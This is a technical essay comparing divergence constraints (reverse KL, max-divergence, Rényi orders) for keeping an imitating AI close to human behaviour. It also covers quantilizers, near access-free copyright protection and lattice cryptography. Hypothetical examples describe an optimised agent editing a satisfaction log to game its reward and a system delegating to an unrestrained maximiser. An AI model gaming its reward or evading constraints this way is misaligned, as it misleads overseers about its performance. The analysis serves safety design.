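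If the demonstrator takes an act one time in a million, a reverse KL limit of 0.0059 nats keeps the imitator's probability of taking it below one in a thousand. Total variation or forward KL would need a limit of about 0.001. For a one-in-a-trillion act, the reverse KL limit rises to 0.02 nats and the other two barely change. The looser limit allows more harmless differences. If the imitator opens 61% of e-mails with "Hi" and the demonstrator opens 60% that way, the reverse KL is only about 0.0002 nats, but the total variation is 0.01, ten times its limit.

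Most of this advantage disappears if the act must stay within a fixed multiple of the human's rate. Keeping a one-in-a-million act from becoming more than ten times likelier requires a reverse KL limit of 0.000014 nats, only about twice the forward KL limit. If the act causes £1 billion of harm, people cause £1,000 of expected harm per task, while a reverse KL limit of 0.01 nats lets the imitator cause up to about £1.6 million. The stricter limit reduces that maximum to £10,000.

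## What does a cap on the likelihood ratio guarantee, and what does it cost?

A designer can limit the max-divergence to log c instead of limiting an average, which means requiring π(x) ≤ c·h(x) for every outcome x. This cap is equivalent to the multiplicative guarantee that π(E) ≤ c·h(E) for every event E. Summing the cap over the outcomes in E gives the guarantee, and the guarantee implies the cap because a single outcome is itself an event.

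A limit on any other measure gives the full guarantee only if it forces every ratio below c. For total variation or KL, that limit must depend on the probability of the rarest outcome, but a designer can set a cap without knowing how rare any outcome is. With c = 10, if people commit an act one time in a trillion, the imitator commits it at most one time in 100 billion.

The same argument covers expected harm. Let L(x) be the harm from outcome x, never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by L(x) and adding up over all outcomes gives

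expected harm under π ≤ c · (expected harm under h).

This formula doesn't include the maximum harm. In the earlier example of an act that costs £1 billion, people cause £1,000 of expected harm per task, so a cap of 10 limits the imitator's expected harm to £10,000 per task. Heavy tails don't weaken the bound either. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, people's average harm is £2, so the same cap limits the imitator's average to £20.

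### Quantilizers

A factor of 10 is useful mainly when developers want the system to score higher than people do, rather than only copy them. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a way to use it in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks the human's possible actions by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of the human's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the human takes each.

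The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and sets the rest to zero. If the last action would overshoot the share, only part of its probability counts. The ratio π(x)/h(x) therefore never exceeds the cap of 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, expected cost is then at most 10 times that of the original distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

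The customer-service worker answers in 90% of cases and edits the satisfaction log, the highest-scoring action, once in a million. A 0.9-quantilizer keeps only the log-editing and nearly all of the answering, so it edits the log 1.1 times in a million cases and answers in all the others. This raises the average reward from 0.59 to 0.60. Reducing q to 0.1 raises log-editing to ten in a million but barely increases the average reward, because answering was already the best common action.

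Under a reverse KL limit, log-editing became far more common once a flaw in the reward overvalued it. The quantilizer edits the log at the same rate even if the reward for doing so is a million, because it uses only the ranking of actions by reward.

The cap also covers indirect routes to harm. A system told to find a good enough plan might build a second system that maximises the score without restraint. MIRI points out that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under the original distribution.

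### Why no other policy does better

Suppose we know that the expected harm people cause is at most k per task, but we don't know which acts cause it. All of it might come from the act x with the largest ratio π(x)/h(x). If that act does k/h(x) of harm and every other act is harmless, the expected harm is k for people and k·π(x)/h(x) for the imitator. So to guarantee that the imitator's expected harm is at most c·k, whichever acts are harmful, we have to keep every ratio at or below c.

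The highest-scoring policy under that restriction gives the top-ranked action all the probability it can have, c·h(x), then does the same for the next action, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/c. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that no policy with the same worst-case limit on harm has a higher expected score. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem was the important part of her work, since ordinary language-model training already includes a penalty for straying from a base policy.

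In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2016) later considered an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty proportional to a Rényi divergence from a base distribution. When the penalty uses max-divergence, the best policy is again a quantilizer, and the size of the penalty helps to determine q.

A developer can get most of the benefit more simply by sampling N actions from the human's distribution h and taking the one with the highest score. The system can output x only if x is among the N samples, which has probability at most N·h(x), so the cap is N regardless of how the system chooses among them. With a cap of 10 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten samples averages 0.91 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

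### Choosing the fraction

The theorem does not specify q. If harm and reward share a scale, a sensible choice is the q that maximises the average score minus the worst-case expected harm, k/q. For the customer-service agent with k = 0.001, exact imitation guarantees a net value of 0.589, and q = 0.9 guarantees 0.599. Once k exceeds 0.09, imitation has the better guarantee, because the extra harm the cap allows outweighs the extra reward. *When to use quantilization* generalises this result: quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions score much better than average, and otherwise imitating is best.

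This calculation assumes that effects missing from the score can only be harmful. Suppose instead that half of a trader's decisions have a hidden effect of +£1,000 on clients and the other half −£1,000, so the average is zero. If the score ranks the harmful half higher, a 0.5-quantilizer makes only those trades, and clients lose £1,000 each time. Expected losses have only doubled, from £500 to £1,000, as the cap allows, but the quantilizer no longer makes the trades whose gains offset them.

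*When to use quantilization* shows that only exact imitation has any guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. When hidden losses have a known maximum, choosing the highest-scoring action also has a guarantee, which may be better than quantilizing's. The case for quantilizing is therefore strongest for tasks where something could go very badly wrong and people rarely do much good that the score doesn't capture.

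### The cost in reward

The table shows how much reward a developer gives up by choosing a cap over a reverse KL limit of the same size. It gives the largest possible gain in average score under each constraint, in standard deviations, assuming that scores under h follow a normal distribution. It also shows how likely a one-in-a-million act can become under each.

| Cap (size in nats) | Gain under cap | Gain under reverse KL | Rare act under cap | Rare act under reverse KL |
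|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.69) | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.0002% | 6.8% |
| 10 (2.3) | 1.75 | 2.15 | 0.001% | 20% |
| 100 (4.6) | 2.67 | 3.03 | 0.01% | 38% |

At 2.3 nats, the cap gives up about a fifth of the possible gain, but its ceiling on the probability of the rare act is 20,000 times lower. That seems a very good trade if the act would be a disaster.

The gains are modest, though. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 multiplies the permitted harm by ten but adds less than one standard deviation to the score. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that applying the method to a generative model adds only a few bits of optimisation for a lot of compute, so developers would probably do better with a bigger model trained for longer. A q-quantilizer selects one action in 1/q, which amounts to log₂(1/q) bits. Ten bits would require a cap of about 1,000 and, if the developer finds the top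 actions by sampling, about a thousand samples per decision.

### Near access-freeness

The reference distribution doesn't have to be a person. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a cap to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted material in its training data. For each protected work C, they choose a "safe" model that never had access to C, and this model takes the place of h. A generative model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

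D(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

where D is a chosen divergence. They measure k in bits, so with max-divergence the cap is 2^k. Let V be the set of outputs that are substantially similar to C. Adding up the cap over V, as before, gives

p(V|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V|x).

The safe model could produce something like C only by coincidence, and the chance of that should shrink exponentially with the length of the work. Barak, in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, calls this a "monkeys on a typewriter" event and adds that accidental resemblance is not infringement under US copyright law. The probability is not small if the prompt contains the protected text and asks for a copy, but Vyas and colleagues think it reasonable to allow this, since a model without access to C would do the same.

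Their result for reverse KL needs an extra assumption. Let Y be the log-ratio log₂[p(y|x)/safe_C(y|x)] for an output y drawn from p. If Y stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ, then for every event E

p(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · safe_C(E|x) + δ.

This cap is approximate, and δ can be too large for it to limit a rare harmful act. The earlier imitator, which raises a one-in-a-million act to one in a thousand while changing little else, has a reverse KL of only 0.0059 nats, but the harmful act's log-ratio is more than a thousand times that average. Treating the act as an exception requires δ = 0.001, so the bound on its probability is no lower than its actual probability.

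### Building the model from two halves

Near access-freeness would be expensive if every protected work needed its own safe model. Vyas and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data into two parts so that each work appears in only one of them. They train a model on each part, q₁ and q₂. Whichever work we pick, one of these models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The final model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two:

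p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, p is at most 1/Z(x) times either of them. To find Z(x), note that the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. Adding this up over all outputs gives 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), so the cap is

c = 1 / [1 − TV(q₁, q₂)].

Suppose each of the two models outputs its own memorised work half the time and the models are otherwise identical. The total variation between them is then ½ and the cap is 2. Each memorised work has probability zero under the model that never saw it, so taking the minimum removes both works. If each model instead outputs its memorised work 1% of the time, the total variation is 0.01 and the cap is about 1.01. This construction makes copying about as rare as coincidence, whereas a model within a total variation of 0.01 from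 a safe model could still copy 1% of the time.

The method fails if the two models have no outputs in common, because then no distribution has a finite max-divergence from both. It also relies on finding every copy of a work. If a work may appear in up to m training examples, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 parts, so at least one part lacks it. For reverse KL, they replace the minimum with the geometric mean √(q₁q₂), again rescaled.

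### What the experiments found

For images, Vyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and added many copies of two images to stand in for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2% of the training set. A diffusion model trained on all the data reproduced both images. They then compared each generated image's probability under this model with its probability under two models trained on separate halves of the data, and redrew any image whose log-ratio exceeded 500 bits. This removed 3.5% of the images. They found no copies among 2,000 images from the filtered model.

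The filter worked because the log-ratios formed two separate clusters, and the upper one consisted entirely of copies. The formal guarantee is much less impressive, since it allows a probability up to 2^501 times the safe model's. Vyas and colleagues estimate that the safe model would produce a pixel-for-pixel copy of a given image with probability around 2^−7680, which would leave the bound below 2^−7000. But that estimate applies only to exact copies. A recognisable copy could take an enormous number of forms, so the total probability of producing one could be much higher.

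The text experiment applied the minimum rule to each token (a word or piece of a word), using pairs of models with 125 and 350 million parameters. Combining the models slightly improved their predictions, with the average loss for the larger pair falling from 3.20 to 3.16. The average k per token was 7% of the next token's entropy for the larger pair and 13% for the smaller one. If those averages held everywhere, the chance of reproducing a protected passage would still fall exponentially with its length, though Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind this calculation will not strictly hold.

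An average over prompts can hide the prompts that matter most. Suppose q₁ has memorised a passage and gives the passage's next word a probability of 99.99%, while q₂ gives it 1%. The smaller of the two probabilities is 1% for that word and adds up to at most 0.01% over all other words. After rescaling, the combined model outputs the memorised word at least 99% of the time. This is within the guarantee, because the total variation is about 0.99, which makes the cap about 100. The cap also applies to each prompt separately, so a user may be able to assemble a protected work over many prompts.

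### One outcome can break the cap

Max-divergence depends only on the largest ratio, regardless of how often it occurs. If people close one e-mail in a trillion with some odd phrase and the imitator does so one time in a billion, the cap has to be at least 1,000, even if the two are otherwise identical. If people never use the phrase but the imitator sometimes does, no finite cap holds. Vyas and colleagues accept that the measure may be too strict for some applications and rule out models that are arguably safe.

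One remedy is approximate max-divergence, with δ set to the total probability, under π, of all outcomes that break the cap. The odd closing phrase then adds only a billionth to δ. But δ is an additive allowance, like a total variation limit, and a single disastrous outcome could account for all of it. To keep a one-in-a-million act within about ten times the human rate, δ has to be well below one in 100,000.

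Another remedy is to apply the cap only to a list of serious acts, such as deleting backups or moving money. The cap then no longer restricts odd phrases, but it also doesn't restrict any disastrous act missing from the list.

### Useful acts that people rarely perform

A cap restricts rare acts, whether or not they are harmful. jessicata illustrates this drawback with Sudoku. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve a puzzle, but the AI can't solve it the way the human does. When the AI learns to imitate how the human fills in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer based on that imitation will also usually fail, even though the AI could solve the puzzle by its own method.

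For instance, if the imitation completes the grid correctly one time in 10,000, a cap of 10 raises the success rate to at most one in 1,000. Reliable success needs a cap of about 10,000, which would also let a one-in-a-million disaster happen up to 1% of the time. A penalty based on a finite Rényi order could let the AI solve the puzzle, but would give little assurance that it did so in a human way. The same problem arises in any task where an AI is used to find solutions that people rarely find.

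The cap does little to prevent omissions either. Applying it to the event that an act E does *not* happen gives π(E) ≥ 1 − c·(1 − h(E)). If people press an emergency stop in 99% of emergencies, a cap of 2 in that situation ensures that the imitator presses it at least 98% of the time. But if the customer-service worker calls a manager in 1% of cases, the bound is negative, so the imitator may never call. A 0.1-quantilizer discards the lowest-scoring 90% of what people do, and if the score overlooks the value of caution, careful habits will be among the first things it discards.

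### When people often get it wrong

A cap does little to limit common mistakes. If people send 3% of refunds to the wrong account, a cap of 10 lets the imitator do so up to 30% of the time. Optimisation could push the rate that high if, say, the score rewards speed and hasty refunds are the ones that go to the wrong account. A designer can add a total variation limit to control common mistakes and use the cap to control rare disasters.

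## What do Rényi divergences offer between KL and the cap?

With a budget of 0.01 nats, reverse KL still lets the imitator commit a one-in-a-million act 0.16% of the time. A cap would keep the act close to one in a million, but one odd phrase at the end of an e-mail can violate it. The Rényi divergences of order a, for a between 1 and infinity, lie between the two. They average a power of the ratio π(x)/h(x), so large ratios count for more than they do under reverse KL, but the largest ratio alone doesn't determine the result as it does under the cap.

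### The event bound

The bound on a rare event comes from Hölder's inequality. For non-negative numbers u(x) and v(x), and for b = a/(a − 1), it states that

Σ u·v ≤ (Σ u^a)^(1/a) · (Σ v^b)^(1/b).

To use it, split the imitator's probability of each outcome in E into two factors, u = π(x)·h(x)^(−1/b) and v = h(x)^(1/b). Their product is π(x), so the left-hand side is π(E). On the right, v^b is h(x), which adds up to h(E), and u^a is π(x)^a·h(x)^(1−a). Summed over every outcome, that last quantity equals exp((a − 1)·D_a), and the sum over E alone can't be larger. Hence

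π(E) ≤ (h(E)·exp(D_a))^((a−1)/a).

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) uses this bound to reassure people whose records are in a database. There, h is the distribution of the published statistics without a person's record, and π is the distribution with it. The bound limits how much more likely a bad outcome becomes if the person takes part.

The bound is a power law in h(E) with an exponent below 1, so it falls as an act becomes rarer for the human, but less than proportionally. If the act becomes a million times rarer, the bound falls a thousandfold at order 2, where the exponent is ½, and about 250,000-fold at order 10, where the exponent is 0.9.

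For small budgets the power law is too generous. It ignores everything the imitator does outside E, and the two-outcome calculation puts that back. At order 2 the result is simple:

π(E) ≤ h(E) + √( h(E)·(1 − h(E))·(exp(D_2) − 1) ).

For a one-in-a-million act and a budget of 0.01 nats, the exact solution at order 2 is 1.0 × 10^-4, a tenth of the power-law value. At order 10, the exact solution is 3.1 × 10^-6 and the power law gives 4.0 × 10^-6. The table gives the exact maximum of π(E) for a budget of 0.01 nats.

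| h(E) | Reverse KL | Order 2 | Order 10 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.0082 | 0.0042 | 0.0016 | 0.00101 |
| 10^-6 | 0.0016 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 3.1 × 10^-6 | 1.01 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-9 | 0.00079 | 3.2 × 10^-6 | 6.3 × 10^-9 | 1.01 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-12 | 0.00052 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 1.3 × 10^-11 | 1.01 × 10^-12 |

A finite order can also control heavy-tailed harm, which reverse KL cannot. If L is the harm from an outcome, Hölder's inequality gives

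average harm under π ≤ exp((a − 1)·D_a/a) · [average of L^b under h]^(1/b).

The heavier the tail of the harm distribution, the higher the order needed to limit the imitator's average harm. In the earlier example, people cause harm above £t with probability 1/t², and £2 on average. At order 10, b is 10/9, the average of L^b is finite, and a budget of 0.01 nats limits the imitator's average harm to £2.09. At order 2, b is 2 and the average of L² is infinite, so the budget doesn't limit the imitator's average harm.

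### Equal budgets are not equally strict

Part of the improvement across each row of the table comes from a stricter constraint. D_a never decreases as the order a rises, so an imitator that stays within 0.01 nats at order 10 also does so at order 2, but one that stays within that limit at order 2 may exceed it at order 10.

The drawback of higher orders is that harmless differences use up more of the budget. For the imitator that opens 61% of e-mails with "Hi" instead of 60%, the divergence is 0.0002 nats for reverse KL, 0.0004 at order 2, 0.0020 at order 10 and 0.0165 for max-divergence. With a budget of 0.01 nats, this difference uses 2% under reverse KL, 20% at order 10, and more than the whole budget under max-divergence.

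When every ratio is close to 1, D_a is roughly a times the reverse KL, so a fairer comparison with 0.01 nats of reverse KL uses 0.02 nats at order 2 and 0.1 at order 10. The maximum probability of a one-in-a-million act is then 1.4 × 10^-4 at order 2 and 4.1 × 10^-6 at order 10, so the Rényi bounds keep most of their advantage over reverse KL.

The rule of thumb fails for larger changes. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the divergences for a system that samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. At order a, the divergence is at most

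[1/(a − 1)] · log[ n^a / (a(n − 1) + 1) ].

For the best of ten answers, the Rényi divergence is 1.66 nats at order 2 and 2.06 nats at order 10. Reverse KL is at most 1.40 nats, and the cap of 10 corresponds to 2.30 nats.

The reward achievable within a given divergence budget also depends on the Rényi order. The table uses a budget of 2.3 nats for every measure and assumes that scores under h follow a normal distribution.

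| Measure | Largest gain in average score (standard deviations) | Maximum for a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.15 | 20% |
| Order 2 | 1.87 | 0.30% |
| Order 10 | 1.77 | 0.0032% |
| Cap | 1.75 | 0.001% |

Replacing the cap with a Rényi bound of order 10 gains almost no reward. The better reason to prefer the Rényi bound is that some imitators break any cap, however loose, even though they are close to people in every way that matters.

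### Two shifted bell curves

Suppose people's steering corrections on a bend follow a normal distribution, and the imitator's follow the same distribution shifted right by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a correction of z standard deviations, the ratio π/h is exp(0.1z − 0.005), which grows without limit as z increases. The max-divergence is therefore infinite, even though no passenger would notice the shift.

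The finite orders are all well behaved. Mironov shows that two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, whose means are μ standard deviations apart, have

D_a = a·μ²/2.

Here D_a is 0.01 nats at order 2 and 0.05 at order 10. Let E be a swerve to the right so sharp that people make it one time in a million and the imitator makes it 1.63 times in a million. The power law gives a maximum of 4.2 in a million at order 10 and 1.68 in a million at order 53, which is nearly exact. At order 1,000 the maximum rises to 150 in a million because D_a has grown to 5 nats, so the highest available order is not always the best.

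If the shift is one standard deviation, total variation is 0.38 and its guarantee is useless for rare swerves. The best Rényi order is about 5, which limits the probability of a swerve to 0.012%, close to the true value of 0.009%. Bai and colleagues point out that, for the bell-shaped distributions of lattice cryptography, total variation and KL (through Pinsker's inequality) give a useful bound only if the shift is much smaller than the probability of the event. With a finite Rényi order, they note, the shift can grow slowly as the event becomes rarer.

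The example depends on the two curves having the same width. If the imitator's corrections vary 10% more than people's, the ratio grows much faster in the tails, and the divergence is infinite at every order from about 5.8 upwards, though it is still finite at order 2.

### The comparison in cryptography

Cryptographers have compared these measures in detail because their security proofs face the same problem. A proof often concerns an ideal scheme with perfect random numbers, but a real computer produces slightly imperfect ones. So they have to show that an attacker who almost never forges a signature under the ideal scheme (h) also almost never forges one under the real scheme (π).

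Bai and colleagues studied BLISS, a digital signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To sign a message, BLISS flips many biased coins, whose probabilities are stored in a table to a fixed number of binary digits. More digits bring the real scheme closer to the ideal one but enlarge the table, which matters on small devices.

With total variation, the rounding errors of all the coins add up, and their total has to stay below the attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a modest running time has a tiny chance against a scheme with 128-bit security, so the table needs 128 digits of precision. KL needs about half as many, because a coin's KL divergence is proportional to the square of its rounding error. The KL proof first involves repeating the attack against enough keys to raise its overall chance of success to 63%, which avoids applying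 Pinsker's inequality to a rare event.

With max-divergence, the number of digits needed doesn't depend on the attacker's chance of success. If there are Q coin flips and each ratio is at most 1 + 2^−p, where p is the number of digits, the overall ratio is at most (1 + 2^−p)^Q. This stays below 2 if p is slightly more than log₂ Q. The table gives Bai and colleagues' results for two versions of BLISS, with 192-bit and 128-bit security.

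| Measure | 192-bit version: digits | Table size (bits) | 128-bit version: digits | Table size (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 192 | 4,032 | 128 | 2,560 |
| KL | 97 | 2,037 | 65 | 1,300 |
| Max-divergence, 2^42 signatures | 57 | 1,197 | 57 | 1,140 |
| Max-divergence, 2^50 signatures | 65 | 1,365 | 65 | 1,300 |
| Max-divergence, 2^64 signatures | 79 | 1,659 | 79 | 1,580 |

For the 192-bit version, max-divergence requires a table 30% to 41% of the size that total variation requires. For the 128-bit version with 2^64 signatures, it does worse than KL because its requirement grows with the number of signatures.

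Order 2 would allow even fewer digits, since the error is again squared. But if the chance of forgery is 2^−100 under the ideal scheme, the power law guarantees only that it is at most about 2^−50 under the real one. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend small orders only when that loss is acceptable.

They also found that total variation better suits one kind of security proof. To break an encryption scheme, an attacker may only need to guess which of two messages was encrypted and be right slightly more than half the time. The attacker's success is then measured by a difference between two probabilities, which a bound on their ratio does little to limit. Bai and colleagues solved this for some problems but not in general. Claims about an imitator can also concern such a difference, such as a promise that it approves refunds equally often for two groups of customers.

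For Falcon, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST selected in 2022, Prest estimates that a Rényi analysis gains about 30 bits of security over one based on total variation at 2^64 signatures. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so 30 bits multiply it by about a billion.

Later work showed that such estimates need care. Gajland, Janneck and Kiltz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Falcon*, point out that the standard proof uses total variation, which can be as large as 2^−34 with Falcon's parameters, and that Falcon had no complete proof of its own. They proved the security of a slightly modified scheme, but its smaller version reached 100 bits at 2^64 signatures, short of the 120-bit target, even after they set aside one loss as an artefact of the proof. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Falcon-type Signatures*, report that a finer analysis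 eliminates the security loss for ordinary forgeries.

This is good evidence that ratios are the right tool for rare events, but it only partly applies to imitating a person, because cryptographers can write down both distributions and calculate every ratio, which nobody can do for a person.

### Trading a score against divergence from a human

In the Rényi-penalised agent that Taylor proposed in 2016 as jessicata, the order is a design choice. The agent picks the distribution π that maximises

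(average score under π) − γ·D_a(π‖m),

where m is a learned model of what a human would do and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At order 1 the best policy has the same exponential form as under a reverse KL limit, known as a softmax, and at infinite order it is a quantilizer.

For orders a between KL and the cap, calculus shows that the best policy drops every action whose score is below some threshold. For the others, the ratio π(x)/m(x) is proportional to the score's excess over the threshold, raised to the power 1/(a − 1). At order 2, the ratio is proportional to the excess itself. At order 10, it is proportional to the ninth root of the excess, so an action needs 512 times the excess to get twice the ratio. At infinite order, the ratio is the same for every action well above the threshold.

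Higher orders therefore give the agent less reason to chase extreme scores. With a fixed limit of 0.01 nats and the worker's own distribution as the reference, the customer-service agent edits the satisfaction log 2.4 times in a million cases at order 2, compared with nine under reverse KL. If a flaw raises the reward for editing from 1 to 10, the rate rises to 31 in a million at order 2 and about 1,500 under reverse KL. At order 2, no reward can push the rate above 101 in a million.

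That last guarantee requires a fixed limit on the divergence, but Taylor's formula only penalizes divergence. An imitator that always commits a one-in-a-million act has a divergence of 13.8 nats at every order, so the penalty for that act is at most 13.8γ. A sufficiently flawed score can outweigh that penalty, even at infinite order. A developer who wants a guarantee about rare acts has to check the divergence of the trained system, whatever penalty they used in training.

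Orders below 1 constrain the agent less than KL does. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that at order 0 the agent is essentially a pure maximiser. It can put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring action, and the divergence stays at zero as long as the agent leaves some probability on everything else the human might do.

### What information about tails adds

Mroueh's theorems bound how much average reward an optimised language model π can gain over its starting model h. The earlier limit for normally distributed rewards, √(2σ_h²·KL(π‖h)), also holds whenever the reward tails under h are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_h. A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the divergence and the reward tails under h.

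Suppose we also know that rewards under the optimised model have normal-like tails with standard deviation σ_π. For any order a between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that

gain ≤ √( 2·[(1 − a)·σ_π² + a·σ_h²]·D_a(π‖h)/a ).

A Rényi bound can be tighter than the KL bound, particularly when the optimised model's rewards vary little. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, ICLR 2026) states that the Rényi bound is tighter if more information about the tails is available.

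For preventing disasters, the useful orders are above 1. The theorem doesn't support low orders in a safety constraint, because it limits only the average gain. Below order 1, the guarantee for a rare act becomes additive again. At order ½, a budget of 0.01 nats allows nearly a 1% chance of an act that people almost never commit, much as total variation does.

A limit on average reward can still help when the reward is a faulty stand-in for what people want. Mroueh shows that if a learned reward overestimates the true reward by more as the model moves further from h, the bound on the true gain shrinks accordingly. This may help explain why further optimisation can make the true reward fall.

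### Choosing the order

To see what the power law loses compared with a cap, rewrite it as

π(E) ≤ h(E)·exp(D_a) · [h(E)·exp(D_a)]^(−1/a).

The first part has the same form as a cap, and the factor in brackets is the loss. If the order a is at least log(1/h(E)), the loss is at most e, or about 2.7. An order of 14 is enough for a one-in-a-million act, and 28 for a one-in-a-trillion act. To choose the order, a designer needs only a rough idea of how rare the act is, which is far less than total variation requires.

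A higher order reduces the loss but increases D_a, so the best order depends on the act and the imitator. In the steering example, the best order is √(2·log(1/h(E)))/μ, which is higher for rarer swerves and lower for larger shifts. Mironov chooses the order in a similar way when he bounds the effect of many data releases.

High orders also share the cap's sensitivity to odd outcomes. The odd closing phrase, which people use once in a trillion e-mails and the imitator once in a billion, contributes a millionth of a nat at order 2, 0.0005 nats at order 3, 0.23 at order 4, and 4.6 at order 10, not far below the 6.9 of max-divergence. Using an order high enough to protect against a one-in-a-million disaster can therefore mean rejecting an imitator over a harmless phrase.

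The designer can ease this conflict by measuring D_a at several orders. All the bounds hold at once, so the designer can use the lowest one for each act. For the larger version of Falcon, Gajland and colleagues calculate that the order its designers recommend, twice the security level in bits, loses 60 bits of security, and that a better choice reduces the loss to 16. Takashima and Takayasu (2015), in *Tighter Security for Efficient Lattice Cryptography via the Rényi Divergence*, had already optimised the order in earlier lattice proofs.

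A designer who prefers to state the guarantee as a cap can convert it. Mironov proves that a budget of ε at order a implies, for any δ between 0 and 1,

π(E) ≤ max( c·h(E), δ ), with c = exp(ε + log(1/δ)/(a − 1)).

If the Rényi divergence of order 10 is capped at 0.01 nats and δ is one in a billion, c is about 10. The imitator is then at most about ten times as likely as people to take any given act, unless its probability of taking that act is below one in a billion. At order 2, the same cap and δ give a c of about a billion, which is too large to offer any protection.

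Raising the order does not penalize omissions more heavily. If a worker calls a manager 1% of the time, and an imitator never does but otherwise behaves the same, the imitator's divergence from the worker is only 0.01005 nats at every order from reverse KL to max-divergence.

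## What happens when the imitator can do things the human never does?

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that have positive probability under it. The imitator's support may include outcomes that the human never produces, such as a command the human has no permission to run. It may also lack outcomes that the human does produce, such as the calls to a manager in the customer-service example.

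In the table below, one imitator puts 1% of its probability on actions the human never takes. The other never takes an action that the human takes 1% of the time. Both otherwise copy the human exactly.

| Measure | Adds 1% | Omits 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0.01005 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.01005 |
| Rényi, any order above 1 | infinite | 0.01005 |
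| Max-divergence | infinite | 0.01005 |
| Rényi, order ½ | 0.01005 | 0.01005 |

Each infinite value comes from a division by zero. Forward KL uses the ratio h/π, and an omission makes π(x) zero. Reverse KL, max-divergence and the Rényi orders above 1 use the ratio π/h, and an addition makes h(x) zero. A mismatch of any size is enough, so reverse KL is infinite even if the added outcome has probability one in a trillion. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that at orders below 1, the Rényi divergence is infinite only if the two distributions have no outcome in common.

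Calculations of a Rényi divergence can easily miss actions that only the imitator takes. For orders above 1, one can usually average (π/h)^a over the human's behaviour, but that average leaves out everything the human never does. Van Erven and Harremoës compare a fair coin with one that always lands heads. The divergence of the first from the second is infinite, but at order 2 the average over the second coin's tosses is ¼. This would make the divergence log ¼, which is negative, and a divergence can't be negative. A developer who tests an imitator only on records of what people did can make the same mistake.

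### Why a good copy still adds outcomes

At each step, a language model uses a softmax to convert token scores into probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every string of tokens has some probability. If the human could never produce one of those strings, reverse KL and max-divergence are infinite, however good the copy is. Cohen and colleagues give a two-outcome example in which the human never takes an act and the imitator takes it with probability ε/2. The forward KL is below ε, however small ε is, but the reverse KL is infinite.

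Training also gives models a reason to spread their probability, because forward KL penalises omissions so heavily. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that a model that can't tell exactly which words are impossible does better by giving all of them a little probability. They therefore describe its next-word distribution as a mixture,

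π(x) = λ·h(x) + (1 − λ)·u(x),

where u is close to uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1.

Even a small amount of u can make a model's output incoherent. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four in its training text. When they mixed it with a uniform distribution, its output turned into nonsense soon after it drew a word from outside the original support. That word created a history that didn't appear in the training text, so the model's next predictions were poor.

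The same hedging appears in theory. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that an imitator's forward KL shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, but the proof needs every action to have some minimum probability. When the situations and actions can be listed, the resulting imitator uses the formula

π(action) = (times the human took it + 1) / (times the situation occurred + number of actions).

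Suppose a worker has five possible actions, one of which is deleting the backups, and never deleted them in 995 recorded cases. The imitator then deletes them with probability 1/1,000. That probability is reasonably cautious as a prediction but alarming when an agent acts on it.

### Is anything truly impossible for a person?

When a person writes text, few strings have exactly zero probability. People occasionally hit keys at random, and someone doing so on a keyboard with 100 symbols would produce a given 20-character string with probability 10^-40.

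No experiment could distinguish a probability of 10^-40 from zero, but reverse KL depends heavily on which it is. If the imitator produces the string one time in a million, its reverse KL is about 0.00008 nats when the human's probability is 10^-40 and infinite when it is zero. The distinction matters less for the stricter measures because they are already large at 10^-40, where the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 64 nats and the max-divergence is 78.

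The zeros in the human's action distribution that matter most for safety probably come from the limits of the human's equipment. An agent with direct access to a server can delete backups that a worker can't, because the worker's screen has no button for it. A person also can't issue a thousand refunds in one second.

Other zeros come only from how developers record behaviour. A language model can often spell the same word with several sequences of tokens, but the software that splits human writing into tokens normally uses only one. The other sequences then have probability zero under the human distribution, even though they produce ordinary text. Comparing finished text instead of tokens removes these zeros, because it adds the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the same text.

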